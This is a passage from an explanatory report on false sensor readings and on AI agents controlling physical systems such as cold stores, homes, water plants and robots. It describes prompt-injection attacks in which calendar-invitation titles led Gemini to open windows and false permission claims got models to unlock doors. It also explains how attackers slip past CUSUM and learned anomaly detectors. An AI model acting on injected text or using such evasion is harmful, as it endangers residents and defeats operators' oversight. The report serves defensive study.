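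These rates are for the strongest phrases. Across all 15 phrases and seven versions of the system prompt, a single phrase stopped the robot in only 2% to 14% of trials, depending on the model and how the audio reached it. Claims about hazards the model could check in the camera image, such as a spill on the floor, seldom worked. A claim that the motor was overheating worked more often, since the model had no motor temperature to compare it with.

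When the system prompt treated audio as trustworthy, the five strongest phrases stopped the robot in 68% of trials on average. A defensive prompt that described all audio as unreliable reduced this to 12%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. With the same prompt, Qwen rarely stopped, but in 88% of trials it answered the warning instead of continuing its task. It was often unproductive under that prompt even without an attack. A text transcript alone gives the model little basis for telling a real warning from a malicious one, regardless of the prompt.

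### Homes and buildings

Homes are full of speech and text that nobody intends as a command. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out and filmed 17 short scenes, each paired with a proposed device action. The system was not supposed to act in 14 of them, for example because the voice came from a television or someone was doing yoga rather than falling. It was supposed to act in the other three, one of which showed someone falling.

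| System | Wrong actions, out of 14 | Right actions, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model, images only | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with scene description | 1 | 0 |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 |
| Several models with a final judge | 1 | 1 |

Every language-model system missed the real fall. The detectors caught it, but only because they acted in every scene. Zhang and colleagues wrote down what a typical detector would do instead of running real ones. Adding transcripts made the vision model less safe, which the researchers attribute to errors in the transcripts. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because a system that never acted would have been right in 14 of 17 scenes (82%).

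Choosing the better of the detectors and the vision model in each scene would have given 16 correct decisions. Nobody has built software to make that choice. Only three scenes required action, so the numbers are better read as examples than as rates.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) gave the clearest demonstration on a commercial product in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, without using false sensor data. They sent calendar invitations with hidden instructions in the titles to their own accounts. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, it read the title into its context. When the user then thanked it, Gemini opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights, depending on the invitation.

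The delay helped the attack get past a safeguard. Gemini used separate agents for the calendar and the home, and the calendar agent could not start the home agent. But the calendar agent's output went to the central model, which could start the home agent. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, as long as the victim's calendar settings let the invitation through.

Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025. In June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working. It said it had added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and software to detect injected prompts. A confirmation request lets a user refuse to open a window they never asked to open. It offers less protection against a false reading, because someone who sees an indoor reading of 8 °C will probably agree to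 turn on the boiler.

### Do newer models resist better?

Larger models are not reliably safer. In Schlichtkrull's tests without protection, the smallest version of Llama 3.1 passed on misleading content in 78% of cases and the largest in 95%. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) compared 12 vision-language models and found that larger ones were generally easier to mislead with text in an image, with Gemini 3 among the most susceptible. One likely reason is that larger models are better at reading text in images, including text meant to mislead them.

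There is some evidence that models are getting better at resisting false information. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments and schedules, and asked them to rate each notice's credibility and then act on it. Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out the harmful action in 29% of cases, while four older or smaller open models did so in 72% to 99%. Without the rating step, Gemini's figure rose to 48%.

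After rating a notice untrustworthy, the models still acted on it in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. A warning about misinformation cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its correct handling of genuine notices from 89% to 48%. The notices were text messages, not sensor readings, but an operator who tells an agent to distrust its sensors could face the same trade-off.

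A low failure rate can still be a problem when an attacker can keep trying. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in more than 30% of test cases when attackers had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 30% over ten attempts would mean about 3.5% per attempt and 97% over a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, and in many cases every attempt may fail. But an agent that reads a sensor feed once a minute takes in 1,440 inputs a day, and an attacker who controls the feed could use each one as another attempt.

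None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in December 2026, which may resist injected instructions much better. A more capable model could also be better at detecting false readings by comparing them with other evidence, for example by noticing that the door log contradicts a thermometer. Greater capability will not help if the false reading is the only evidence the model has.

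## Can a system tell false readings from true ones?

Software can detect many false readings, but every method relies on something the attacker is assumed to be unable to change, such as a secret key, a neighbouring thermometer or the physics of a room. An attacker who can also change or imitate that will usually escape detection.

### Signatures, counters and attestation

A signature lets the receiver detect a message that someone forged or changed on the way. If only the cold store's gateway checks the thermometers' signatures, a compromised gateway can still alter every reading it forwards. The cloud service can detect such changes if it checks the signatures itself, but the gateway then has to forward every reading in full, because an average would not carry any thermometer's valid signature.

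To stop replays, the thermometer can number its messages and sign each number together with the reading. If the last message was number 5,120, the receiver rejects anything numbered 5,120 or lower. A jump to 5,124 shows that three messages are missing. However, an attacker could hold back message 5,121 for an hour and then deliver it in the correct order. The receiver could not detect this delay from the numbers alone, so it also needs a signed measurement time and a limit on how old a reading can be.

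Attestation is a cryptographic report that shows what software a device is running. The receiver sends the device a random number. A protected part of the device's chip calculates a fingerprint of the firmware, a short code that changes if any part of the firmware changes, and signs it together with the random number. The receiver compares the fingerprint with the manufacturer's. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old report. With attestation, the heating utility in Lviv could have noticed that its controllers were running older firmware.

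The report covers only what the chip measures. Calibration constants differ from one thermometer to the next, so manufacturers may store them outside the firmware, where the fingerprint does not include them. A fingerprint taken at startup also misses an attacker who later gets in through a flaw in the running program.

| Cause of the false reading | Signature | Counter and time | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
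| Someone changes the message on the network | Detects it | No help | No help |
| Someone replays last night's messages | No help | Detects it | No help |
| The thermometer runs altered firmware | No help | No help | Usually detects it |
| Someone changes a calibration constant | No help | No help | Only if the fingerprint includes it |
| Someone warms the probe | No help | No help | No help |

To detect a warmed probe, the software has to examine the readings themselves.

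### Plausibility checks on the Paris readings

Weather services have checked their readings automatically for decades. NORDKLIM, a climate cooperation between the Nordic countries, distinguishes checks that use one station's data from spatial checks that compare several stations. The single-station checks flag a value that is outside the normal range, has changed too fast, or is inconsistent with the station's other measurements. The suspicious readings from Charles de Gaulle airport on 15 April 2026 show how much each check can contribute.

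A range check would not have flagged the reading, since 21.9 °C is an ordinary spring temperature in Paris. The rise from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes is more suspicious, because it equals 25 °C an hour at a time of day when the air normally cools. But the average change was only 0.42 °C a minute, so a check that allowed up to 2 °C between one-minute readings would have missed it. A limit of 3 °C over any 12 minutes would have caught it.

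A sudden change can also be real. According to CzechCrunch's *Sázkaři na Polymarketu zřejmě vzali fén a zmanipulovali pařížský teploměr*, which cites the *Financial Times*, members of a French weather forum first attributed the temperature spike of 6 April to a faulty sensor or possibly an evening storm. They suspected something else only when another spike occurred nine days later.

The fall in relative humidity on 15 April makes an electrical fault in the thermometer unlikely, but it does not identify the source of the heat, since the sun and a hairdryer would both lower relative humidity. Neither would change the dew point, the temperature at which water would begin to condense. A check for consistency between the temperature and humidity readings would therefore pass them in either case.

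Comparison with other stations gives much stronger evidence. Clubic reports that on 6 April the other stations recorded no such rise and no change in wind or humidity, which makes a passing weather front unlikely. The spike of 15 April was just as isolated. In DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, Ruben Hallali, who had reported the spike to Météo-France, also found it significant that it came within the period that decided a bet. Michigan Public reports that the winning bet on 15 April was 20 times larger than the trader's typical wager. The betting platform had this information, but software that checks only weather data would not.

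Spatial checks take time because the software must wait until enough stations have reported. NORDKLIM's alternative is to compare a reading with a weather forecast model, which is available immediately. An hour's delay would matter for an aircraft about to land, but hardly for a bet on the day's highest temperature.

Private weather stations could supply more nearby readings for comparison. The Met Office's *Crowdsourcing PWS Quality Control* (2023) tested software that checks their readings and found it effective for temperature and pressure, though the study had only one good case. Extra stations would help less if an attacker could register several of their own.

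A more patient attacker could have passed all these checks. Adding 1 °C gradually in the early afternoon would have raised the day's maximum and looked like the effect of a little more sunshine. Stations a few kilometres apart often differ by that much. An attacker could also raise the readings of several stations together, for instance by altering them on a shared server, so that the false values were consistent with each other.

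Tighter limits also reject true readings. In December 2017, the US weather agency NOAA reported that its quality-control software had removed more than a year of temperatures from Utqiaġvik, in northern Alaska. The town had warmed so quickly compared with its neighbours that the software treated the change as an error. Systems can limit this damage by keeping suspicious values and labelling them. An expert team of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) proposed separate flags for good, inconsistent, doubtful and erroneous values, so that users can decide how much certainty they need.

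### Predicting readings and accumulating the errors

Fixed limits have to be loose because they must allow for every normal situation. Software can use much tighter limits if it predicts each reading from a model of the system. In the cold store, the model might use the compressor's running time, the door log and the outdoor temperature. The residual *r* is again the size of the difference between the actual and predicted readings. A threshold on single residuals, like the one used in state estimation, misses a small error that persists.

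The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up such errors. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives it in this form, starting from *S*₀ = 0:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *S*ₖ + *r*ₖ − δ)

The allowance δ is slightly larger than the usual residual, so the sum *S* stays near zero in normal operation. When *S* exceeds a threshold γ, the software raises an alarm and resets *S* to zero.

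Suppose δ is 0.2 °C, γ is 1 °C, and someone makes the thermometer read too low from the fourth reading on.

| Reading | Residual (°C) | Change in sum | Sum (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1, but not below zero | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 (attack begins) | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 1.1, alarm |

No residual exceeds 0.6 °C, so a detector that checked each residual separately against a 0.7 °C threshold would have missed the attack. CUSUM detects it at the fourth false reading.

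A lower γ would catch the attack sooner but cause more false alarms. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), which studies attacks on water networks, uses historical data to tune both settings to reach the desired false-alarm rate. The operator has to repeat this tuning after any change that alters the usual residuals, such as a new compressor or different delivery times.

An attacker who knows δ can keep every residual at 0.2 °C so that the sum never grows. If the model predicts each reading mainly from the previous one, the false readings also shift its predictions. The attacker can then lower the reported temperature by 0.2 °C a minute, making it 2 °C too low after ten minutes. A model that ignores past readings avoids this problem, but its own errors build up over time.

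*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out that CUSUM is designed for changes that persist, so an attacker can also avoid detection by pausing the false data before the sum reaches the threshold. With the settings above, three false readings with residuals of 0.5 °C raise the sum to 0.9. Nine normal readings with residuals of 0.1 °C bring it back to zero, and the attacker can start again. A quarter of all readings are then false but raise no alarm, which could be enough to change a decision that depends on the highest or lowest value.

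CUSUM still limits how far an undetected attacker can push a system off course. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) derived an upper limit for CUSUM and for a test that uses one measurement at a time, and illustrated the advantage of using past readings in a simulated chemical reactor. The limit applies only if the false readings leave some trace in the residuals. An attacker who can make the false readings agree perfectly with the model, as in the attacks on power grids, leaves no trace for CUSUM to add up.

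### Tests on water-treatment plants

Many researchers test their detectors on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It reproduces the six stages of a real treatment plant, and researchers can attack it without endangering anyone's water. *SRLR* (2025) describes the dataset recorded there, which covers 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. The normal period provides 495,000 samples for training. Attacks make up about 12.14% of the 449,919 test samples.

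*Time Constant* (2024) tested a detector on the live plant. The detector measures how long equipment and the process take to respond to a command and passes these times to CUSUM. For example, a false report that a valve has opened may arrive too early or too late. The detector caught at least 80% of the attacks in each of four categories, all involving switching equipment on or off. It was less effective against other types, probably because attacks that don't switch equipment leave it fewer response times to measure.

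*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) tested two detectors, CUSUM and PASAD, on a simulated plant. In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands to the equipment and alters the readings to hide the effect. Both detected the attack, but PASAD, which learns the normal pattern of a sensor's signal, did so much earlier and by a larger margin. Neither detector could raise a false alarm in the runs without attacks, because the researchers set both thresholds slightly above the highest value seen in those runs. The study therefore does not show how often either would raise a false alarm in a year of normal operation.

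### How scoring can flatter a detector

The usual scores can make a useless detector look good. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacked samples that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall alone doesn't show whether a detector is useful, because one that always raises an alarm has a recall of 100%. In *SRLR*'s comparison on a system that controls the frequency of a power grid, the learned detector DAGMM found every attacked sample, but its precision was about 16%, so roughly five of every six alarms were false.

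A more serious distortion comes from a convention called point adjustment. If a detector flags even one sample during an attack, the evaluator counts every sample of that attack as detected. The reasoning is that one alarm would be enough to alert an operator, but the convention gives long attacks a great deal of credit for a lucky guess. Take a detector that ignores the data and flags 1% of samples at random, and suppose each attack lasts 600 samples. The chance of at least one alarm during an attack is

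1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

With SWaT's share of attacked samples, the scores are as follows.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always raises an alarm | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |
| Random alarms, each sample counted separately | 12% | 1% | 0.02 |
| The same random alarms with point adjustment | 93% | 99.8% | 0.96 |

Kim, Choi and colleagues made this criticism in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) and showed that random scores could outperform published detectors under the convention. A buyer comparing detectors should therefore ask how many separate attacks each one caught, how quickly it caught them, and how many false alarms it raised per day.

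### Learned detectors and attackers who know them

Engineers can build a learned detector without writing down the physics. One common type, the encoder-decoder, compresses a sequence of readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Because it trains only on normal data, it reconstructs normal sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

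*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) identifies a basic weakness in this approach. If roadside sensors are tracking a braking car, an attacker can replace their data with readings of a car moving at a constant speed. The detector accepts the false sequence because cars often move that way. The error can be as large as the difference between any two normal movements.

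One defense uses software to group the sensors that measure the same quantity and predict what a correct sensor should report now, based on earlier data that passed the checks. It discards readings that do not match the prediction. In tests, the attacker could choose any values for the affected sensors and switch to different sensors at every step. The defender did not know how many sensors were giving false readings.

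The resulting estimates were almost as good as those of a comparison method that was given a list of the false sensors, as long as the attackers did not know about the defence. Attackers who knew the details could do more damage to this simple version. Fang and colleagues therefore calculated the worst possible attack and added further checks. These checks greatly reduced the worst-case error, bringing it close to that of the comparison method even with many false sensors, but they made the estimates slightly less accurate when there was no attack.

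This is consistent with the rule that no method can always recover the truth once half the sensors are false, because the software starts with a history of accepted readings and has been trained to predict what should follow. If an attacker controlled the sensors from the beginning, that history would be false too. The numerical tests cover a limited set of cases, although the worst-case calculation is more informative than a test against a few attacks the researchers happened to choose.

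Earlier detectors for industrial plants did worse against informed attackers. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on SWaT from a learned detector by altering an average of only 2.87 of 12 sensors. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old data worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the monitored values. But false data that followed the plant's learned patterns evaded several kinds of detector and could be calculated fast enough to use on a running plant. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* also describes an attack that changes only the arrival times of network data, not the values, so a check on the values alone would not cover it.

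### Active checks

All the checks so far observe the system passively. Replayed data can pass many of them, because the readings are genuine and obey the physics of the store. Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, proposed adding a small random signal to the control commands and looking for its effect in the readings. Other researchers call this physical watermarking. The command becomes

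*u*ₖ = *u*ₖ* + *w*ₖ

Here *u*ₖ* is the command the controller would normally send, and *w*ₖ is the secret random addition. A recording contains the effect of old additions instead of the current ones that affect live readings.

In a simplified version of the test for the cold store, the software randomly changes the cooling a little every minute, so that the next reading is 0.05 °C higher or lower than it would otherwise be. It records +1 for a change that should warm the air and −1 for one that should cool it. It then multiplies each number by the actual reading minus the reading expected without the change, and averages the results. The average should be about 0.05 °C for live readings and zero for a recording.

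Ordinary errors of 0.1 °C at first hide the difference between live data and a recording. After *N* readings, the average has a typical error of 0.1 ÷ √*N*. This is 0.05 °C after four readings, which is too large to tell the two apart, but 0.01 °C after 100, which is small enough. Halving the random signal would require 400 readings for the same certainty, so the operator has to choose between disturbing the store more and detecting attacks later. Mo and Sinopoli showed that the loss in control performance grows in proportion to the variance of the added signal. Frequent changes may also wear out the compressor.

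Watermarking fails if the attacker can read the commands and has a good model of the store, because the attacker can then calculate the effect of each addition and include it in the false data. The correlation test can also miss a steady error. If someone adds 5 °C to every live reading, the small random changes remain, so the software needs another check to detect the shift. Watermarking also requires equipment that can influence the quantity being measured, so Météo-France could not use it to check weather readings at Charles de Gaulle.

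PyCRA, which Shoukry, Martin and colleagues published in 2015, applies a similar idea to active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back, as radar and lidar do. At random moments, the sensor stops transmitting but keeps listening. It should receive nothing, so any signal it still picks up must come from somewhere else. An attacker can stop transmitting too, but needs time to notice that the sensor has stopped. If that takes 10 microseconds and the sensor takes a sample every microsecond, about ten samples will contain the false signal.

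PyCRA's defence depends on the sensor sampling faster than the attacker can react. In *Sampling Race* (2016), Shin, Son and colleagues added PyCRA's check to a medical drop counter, which uses light to count the drops in an infusion. They bypassed the check with a cheap microcontroller that reacted between the sensor's samples. Faster sampling would make the attack harder, but it needs better electronics and more power. The sensor also cannot measure anything while its signal is off, and the method does not work for a thermometer, which sends out no signal.

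### Comparing motion sensors in phones and IoT devices

Phones already contain sensors that can check one another. Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues, in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, compared the gyroscope, which measures rotation, with the magnetometer, which measures the surrounding magnetic field. When a phone turns, the Earth's field appears to turn the other way. If **ω** is the rate of rotation and **B** the measured field, the two sensors should satisfy

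d**B**/d*t* = −**ω** × **B**

where × is the vector product. For example, if a phone turns at 10 degrees per second about an axis at right angles to a field of 20 microtesla, the magnetometer reading should change by about 3.5 microtesla per second. If the gyroscope reports this rotation while the magnetometer reading stays constant, one of them is probably wrong. Sound that disturbs a gyroscope does not affect the magnetometer, and a magnetic coil does not affect the gyroscope.

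The researchers attacked the devices with ultrasound or a magnetic coil and ran the comparison live. It was 97% to 99% accurate on two Android phones and 95.7% accurate on a small IoT device, but only 74.4% accurate on recorded data from an iPhone SE. The defence needed no new hardware, and an idle phone running their defences continuously would run out of battery 1.6 minutes sooner. Steel beams and electric motors can disrupt the comparison, because the formula assumes a constant magnetic field.

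The researchers also tried a classifier that looked for abnormal patterns in one sensor's readings. A simple version was 98.9% accurate on recorded gyroscope data from a Galaxy S5 phone, but in its first live test it produced many false alarms and missed many attacks. It used only the overall strength of the rotation, which did not separate attacks from ordinary activities. When the researchers gave it separate data for each of the three axes, its live accuracy rose to about 98%.

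An attacker who can make the gyroscope output a recording of real movement can still evade the single-sensor classifier. Comparing readings from two sensors can detect this attack, unless the attacker controls both. To simulate the attack, Tharayil and colleagues paired gyroscope and magnetometer readings from different sessions, so that each sensor's readings were normal but the two sets did not match.

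The training data contained as many attacks as normal recordings, whereas real attacks on a phone are rare. If the detector made a decision every second and wrongly flagged 2% of normal seconds, it would raise 1,728 false alarms a day on a phone that nobody had attacked.

### Why rare false alarms still overwhelm operators

The problem grows with the number of sensors. A network of 10,000 sensors that each report once a minute produces

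10,000 × 60 × 24 = 14.4 million readings a day

If the detector checks 14.4 million correct readings a day and wrongly flags 0.01% of them, it raises 1,440 false alarms, or one a minute. If an employee needs five minutes to investigate each alarm, the work takes 120 hours a day and requires 15 people working eight-hour shifts.

Employees who check the detector's alarms would find nothing wrong almost every time, even though it is right about 99.99% of normal readings and 90% of false ones. Suppose an attacker falsifies one sensor for an hour, producing 60 false readings. The detector flags 54 of them, but it also flags 1,440 normal readings, so only 3.6% of its 1,494 alarms are real.

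Waiting for two alarms in a row from the same sensor reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if errors were independent, because whatever causes one error often causes the next. With independent errors, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01% of 0.01%, or about one false alarm a week across the whole network. If a false alarm instead has a 10% chance of being followed by another, about 144 pairs of false alarms a day remain. Attackers can also adapt to the rule by falsifying only every other reading.

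Existing tests are too small to show that a detector is good enough for such a network. SWaT's test data contains about 395,000 normal samples. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on them and the samples were independent, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.00076% (with 95% confidence). In a network producing 14.4 million readings a day, that would be about 109 daily false alarms. Successive samples from a plant are far from independent, so the evidence is even weaker. An operator can get a better estimate by running the detector on its own sensors for several months before letting an alarm change any decision.

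## How can a system stay safe when its readings may be wrong?

Designers can limit the harm from an undetected false reading by restricting what the system may do in response to any reading. They can set expiry times for readings, limit how far and how fast the system may act, add a separate hard-wired cut-out, define a fallback state and keep manual operation possible. Each measure has a drawback, because the restrictions also apply when the readings are correct.

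Suppose the cold store warms by 0.5 °C an hour with the compressors off and cools by 1 °C an hour with them on. The compressors must then run for 20 minutes of every hour to hold it at 3 °C. The food is at risk above 5 °C, and milk starts to freeze at about −0.5 °C.

### Expiry times and limits on action

An expiry time is the age at which software must stop using a reading. If the air can warm by 0.1 °C a minute while the door is open, a reading of 3 °C could be out of date by 2 degrees after

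(5 − 3) ÷ 0.1 = 20 minutes

so the software should not rely on it for longer than that. A shorter expiry time is safer but causes more false stops. Suppose a thermometer reports every five minutes and the radio link loses one message in ten at random. With a 20-minute limit, the reading expires only if four messages in a row go missing, about once in 39 days. With a 10-minute limit, two are enough, and that happens two or three times a day. Real losses come in clusters, for instance when a pallet blocks the signal, so both figures are optimistic.

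Limits on the compressors' running time help against false readings that are too recent for expiry times to reject, because the limits apply whatever the thermometers report. The table compares a store without such limits to one where the compressors must run for between 15 and 30 minutes in every hour.

| Situation | No limits | 15 to 30 minutes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| False low readings keep the compressors off: time to reach 5 °C | 4 hours | 16 hours |
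| Someone keeps the probe warm: time to reach −0.5 °C | 3.5 hours | 14 hours |
| Readings are correct after a warm delivery: time to cool from 7 to 3 °C | 4 hours | 16 hours |

The last row shows the drawback of this approach. The wholesaler could lift the upper limit after each delivery, but an attacker who can forge a delivery record could then lift it too.

Limits on the set point protect against a misled agent, but not against a wrong thermometer reading. If the controller accepts only set points between −1 and 4 °C and moves them by at most 0.5 °C an hour, an agent needs eight hours to get from 3 °C to −1 °C. The same limit means the agent must start four hours ahead to cool the store by 2 °C before a delivery. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports similar advice from Michael Hoffman of the SANS Institute, a security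 training organisation. He recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping the speed of changes, flagging unusual values and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes.

### A cut-out that bypasses the software

A hard-wired cut-out is a switch in the power supply that works without software or a network. In the cold store, it could be a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and disconnects the compressors at 0 °C. It would prevent the milk from freezing even if an attacker controlled every thermometer, the gateway and the cloud account. It needs to be placed away from the thermometer, because a heater that warmed both the thermometer and the strip would defeat it.

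Such switches are not very precise. If this one is accurate to within 1 °C, it may disconnect the compressors anywhere between −1 and 1 °C. Disconnecting them at 1 °C could cause false stops near the fan, where the air is coldest, while waiting until −1 °C could let some milk freeze. The switch protects only against cold, so protection against warmth requires another switch that starts the compressors at, say, 6 °C.

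### Fallback states and manual operation

When its readings expire or contradict one another, the cold store could fall back to 20 minutes of cooling an hour. On an ordinary day this keeps the temperature roughly steady. On a hot day, when the store gains 0.8 °C an hour instead of 0.5 °C, it still warms by 0.3 °C an hour on this schedule and reaches 5 °C in just under seven hours. Someone has to arrive before then with a handheld thermometer and run the compressors manually.

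Manual operation requires trained people, and many plants may not be able to keep it up for long. In an industrial survey covered in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure* (Zorz, 2026), only 15% of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours.

The right fallback depends on what happens when the machine stops.

| System | Effect of stopping | Possible fallback | What the fallback needs |
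|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | It cools down | Heater off | A working switch |
| Ventilator | The patient may not get enough air | Fixed breathing rate and pressure, with an alarm | Power, air and a nurse within earshot |
| Car on a motorway | Other cars may hit it | Slow down and pull over | The position of the lane and of nearby traffic |

The car is the hardest case because its fallback needs the same kind of information that has just become unreliable. If it loses its position estimate, it may have to reach the roadside using cameras alone. Even for one machine, the safe fallback can change with the circumstances. A lock that stays shut when its data are missing keeps burglars out, but on an escape route it could trap people in a fire.

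### Attackers who trigger the fallback on purpose

An attacker may want the system to stop. Jamming the thermometers' radio makes their readings expire, and an ice pack on the cut-out switches off the compressors. Hoffman warns that a compromised AI system could send a set point that triggers a protective shutdown in industrial equipment. The short warnings that stopped simulated home robots also set off a response that the designers wanted.

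Designers should therefore judge a fallback by how much harm an attacker could do by keeping the system in it. The 20-minute schedule does well, since a jammer would have to operate for most of a hot day before the food was at risk. A cut-out that stays off until an engineer resets it does badly, because someone could trip it by briefly touching it with an ice pack, and the store would reach 5 °C in four hours. A cut-out that reconnects when it warms up is better, if the controller limits how often the compressors restart.

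The fallback must also be at least as secure as normal operation. If it relies on a spare thermometer that nobody has checked for years, or opens a maintenance login with a shared password, forcing the system into fallback may be the easiest way to attack it. After repeated false stops, staff may lengthen the expiry time or disconnect the cut-out, which leaves the system open to a later attack.

### What CISA and its partners advise

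In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine-learning models, language models and agents.

The agencies warn that "collecting high-quality, normalized sensor data can be difficult", especially when the equipment is spread over many sites. They discuss this mainly as a problem for training models. For live operation, they advise teaching staff to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses.

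They recommend limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, and urge caution where AI directly influences control because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They tell operators to decide in advance when to switch from AI to conventional automation or manual control, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI system. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Under this advice, an agent in the cold store could still propose set points, but it should not be able to change the cut-out or the running-time limits.

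The agencies give no figures for expiry times or rates of change, which would differ from plant to plant. Later guidance covers other points. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by Australia's cyber security centre in May 2026, recommends approved lists of tools, fail-safe defaults, and human approval for high-stakes actions. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the US National Security Agency has since advised operators of defence systems to continuously verify every user, device and communication. Such checks would make readings harder to forge but would not reveal that a probe had been warmed.

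Practice lags behind the advice. In a SANS survey reported by Help Net Security, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands to control systems. Worse, in another 26%, the organisation was unsure whether the AI could do so.

### A fixed list of permitted actions

An agent can do less damage if ordinary software checks each command against a fixed list of conditions before the command reaches a device. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for a smart home, called Edge SkillGuard. In its main example, one agent asks another to unlock the front door, and the software allows this only if seven conditions hold. Four concern a permit, which the home's main agent must have issued to this requester, for this door and for the current state of the system. The other three are that the evidence that someone is home comes from an accepted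 source, the presence reading is less than 30 seconds old, and the home is not in holiday or lockdown mode. If any required item is missing, the door stays locked.

The check ignores the wording of the request, so a false claim such as "the resident has confirmed" has no effect on it, though such claims did affect the language models. Without a rule, Mistral Small 24B stopped without acting on 58 of 60 plain requests that it should have refused, but when the message added a false claim of permission, the model unlocked the door in 53 of 60 cases.

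Zhan and colleagues tested several safeguards on six configurations of four open models.

| Safeguard | Unauthorised requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| One-line rule to confirm that the resident is home | 91% |
| All seven conditions in writing, with a tool to read the home's state | 25% |
| A separate language model as checker | 18% |
| Edge SkillGuard, in a separate test with five sets of rules | 0 of 682 |

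Edge SkillGuard also allowed all 150 legitimate requests in its test, while the language-model checker wrongly blocked up to 40%, depending on the model. Each decision took about a thousandth of a second. The test used no real lock, so it covers the decision but not the hardware.

The experiment assumes that an attacker cannot spoof the sensors. If someone fakes the resident's phone signal, the presence reading passes the check because it is fresh and comes from an accepted source. A fixed list therefore limits what a false reading can cause, but the reading can still trigger an action on the list.

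The list can also restrict the values in a command. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) gives every parameter a range and a unit, so that a model does not send a Fahrenheit value of 72 to a device that uses Celsius. In tests with a smart lamp and five models, the check stopped all 138 unauthorised attempts to restart the lamp in one category of attack, but only 125 of 160 commands that resulted from prompt injection. The other 35 put the attacker's text in the lamp's label, which allowed some free text. Numbers are easier to restrict. *APEXA* (2026) describes checks on motors at an X-ray research facility that refuse excessive speeds and any single move of more than half the motor's range. On a simulated controller, the checks blocked all 200 dangerous test cases.

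A command can satisfy every rule and still be dangerous. For example, switching off the compressors for 45 minutes is harmless at 3 °C but unwise at 4.9 °C. *TwinGridShield* (2026) addresses this problem for power grids by predicting the result of each command and blocking those that would lead to an unsafe state. Its guarantee holds only if the modelled state of the grid matches the real one, so false readings can undermine that guarantee.

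Checks can also be so strict that the system rarely uses the agent's plans. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) let language models choose from ten permitted network defences, and ordinary software checked each plan. The software rejected 496 of 500 plans in one test and 995 of 1,000 in another, and used a simple fallback instead. Jamshidi and colleagues consider this desirable in a safety-critical system. But the reasons they list account for only 22 rejections in the first test and 40 in the second, so it is hard to tell how many of the plans were unsafe.

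### Testing by deliberate fault injection

Fault injection means introducing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. Many tests measure only the error in a model's prediction, which can be a poor guide to harm. The cold store starts its second compressor when the reading stays above 5 °C for ten minutes, so a one-minute spike to 40 °C has no effect. A constant error of −1 °C is much smaller, but when the store is at 5.5 °C, it lowers the reading to 4.5 °C and keeps the second compressor off. A useful test therefore records the reading, the prediction, the command and the resulting temperature of the food.

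Zhan and colleagues' door experiment measured both the model's judgement and the resulting command. They changed one item of the home's recorded state at a time, for example by making the presence reading one or two seconds too old. When all seven conditions were written out, two of the six configurations accepted every such reading and the other four accepted none, though each was tested on only four cases. Edge SkillGuard blocked the command whatever the model had decided. Across the whole experiment, it blocked all 5,550 proposals that the home's state did not permit.

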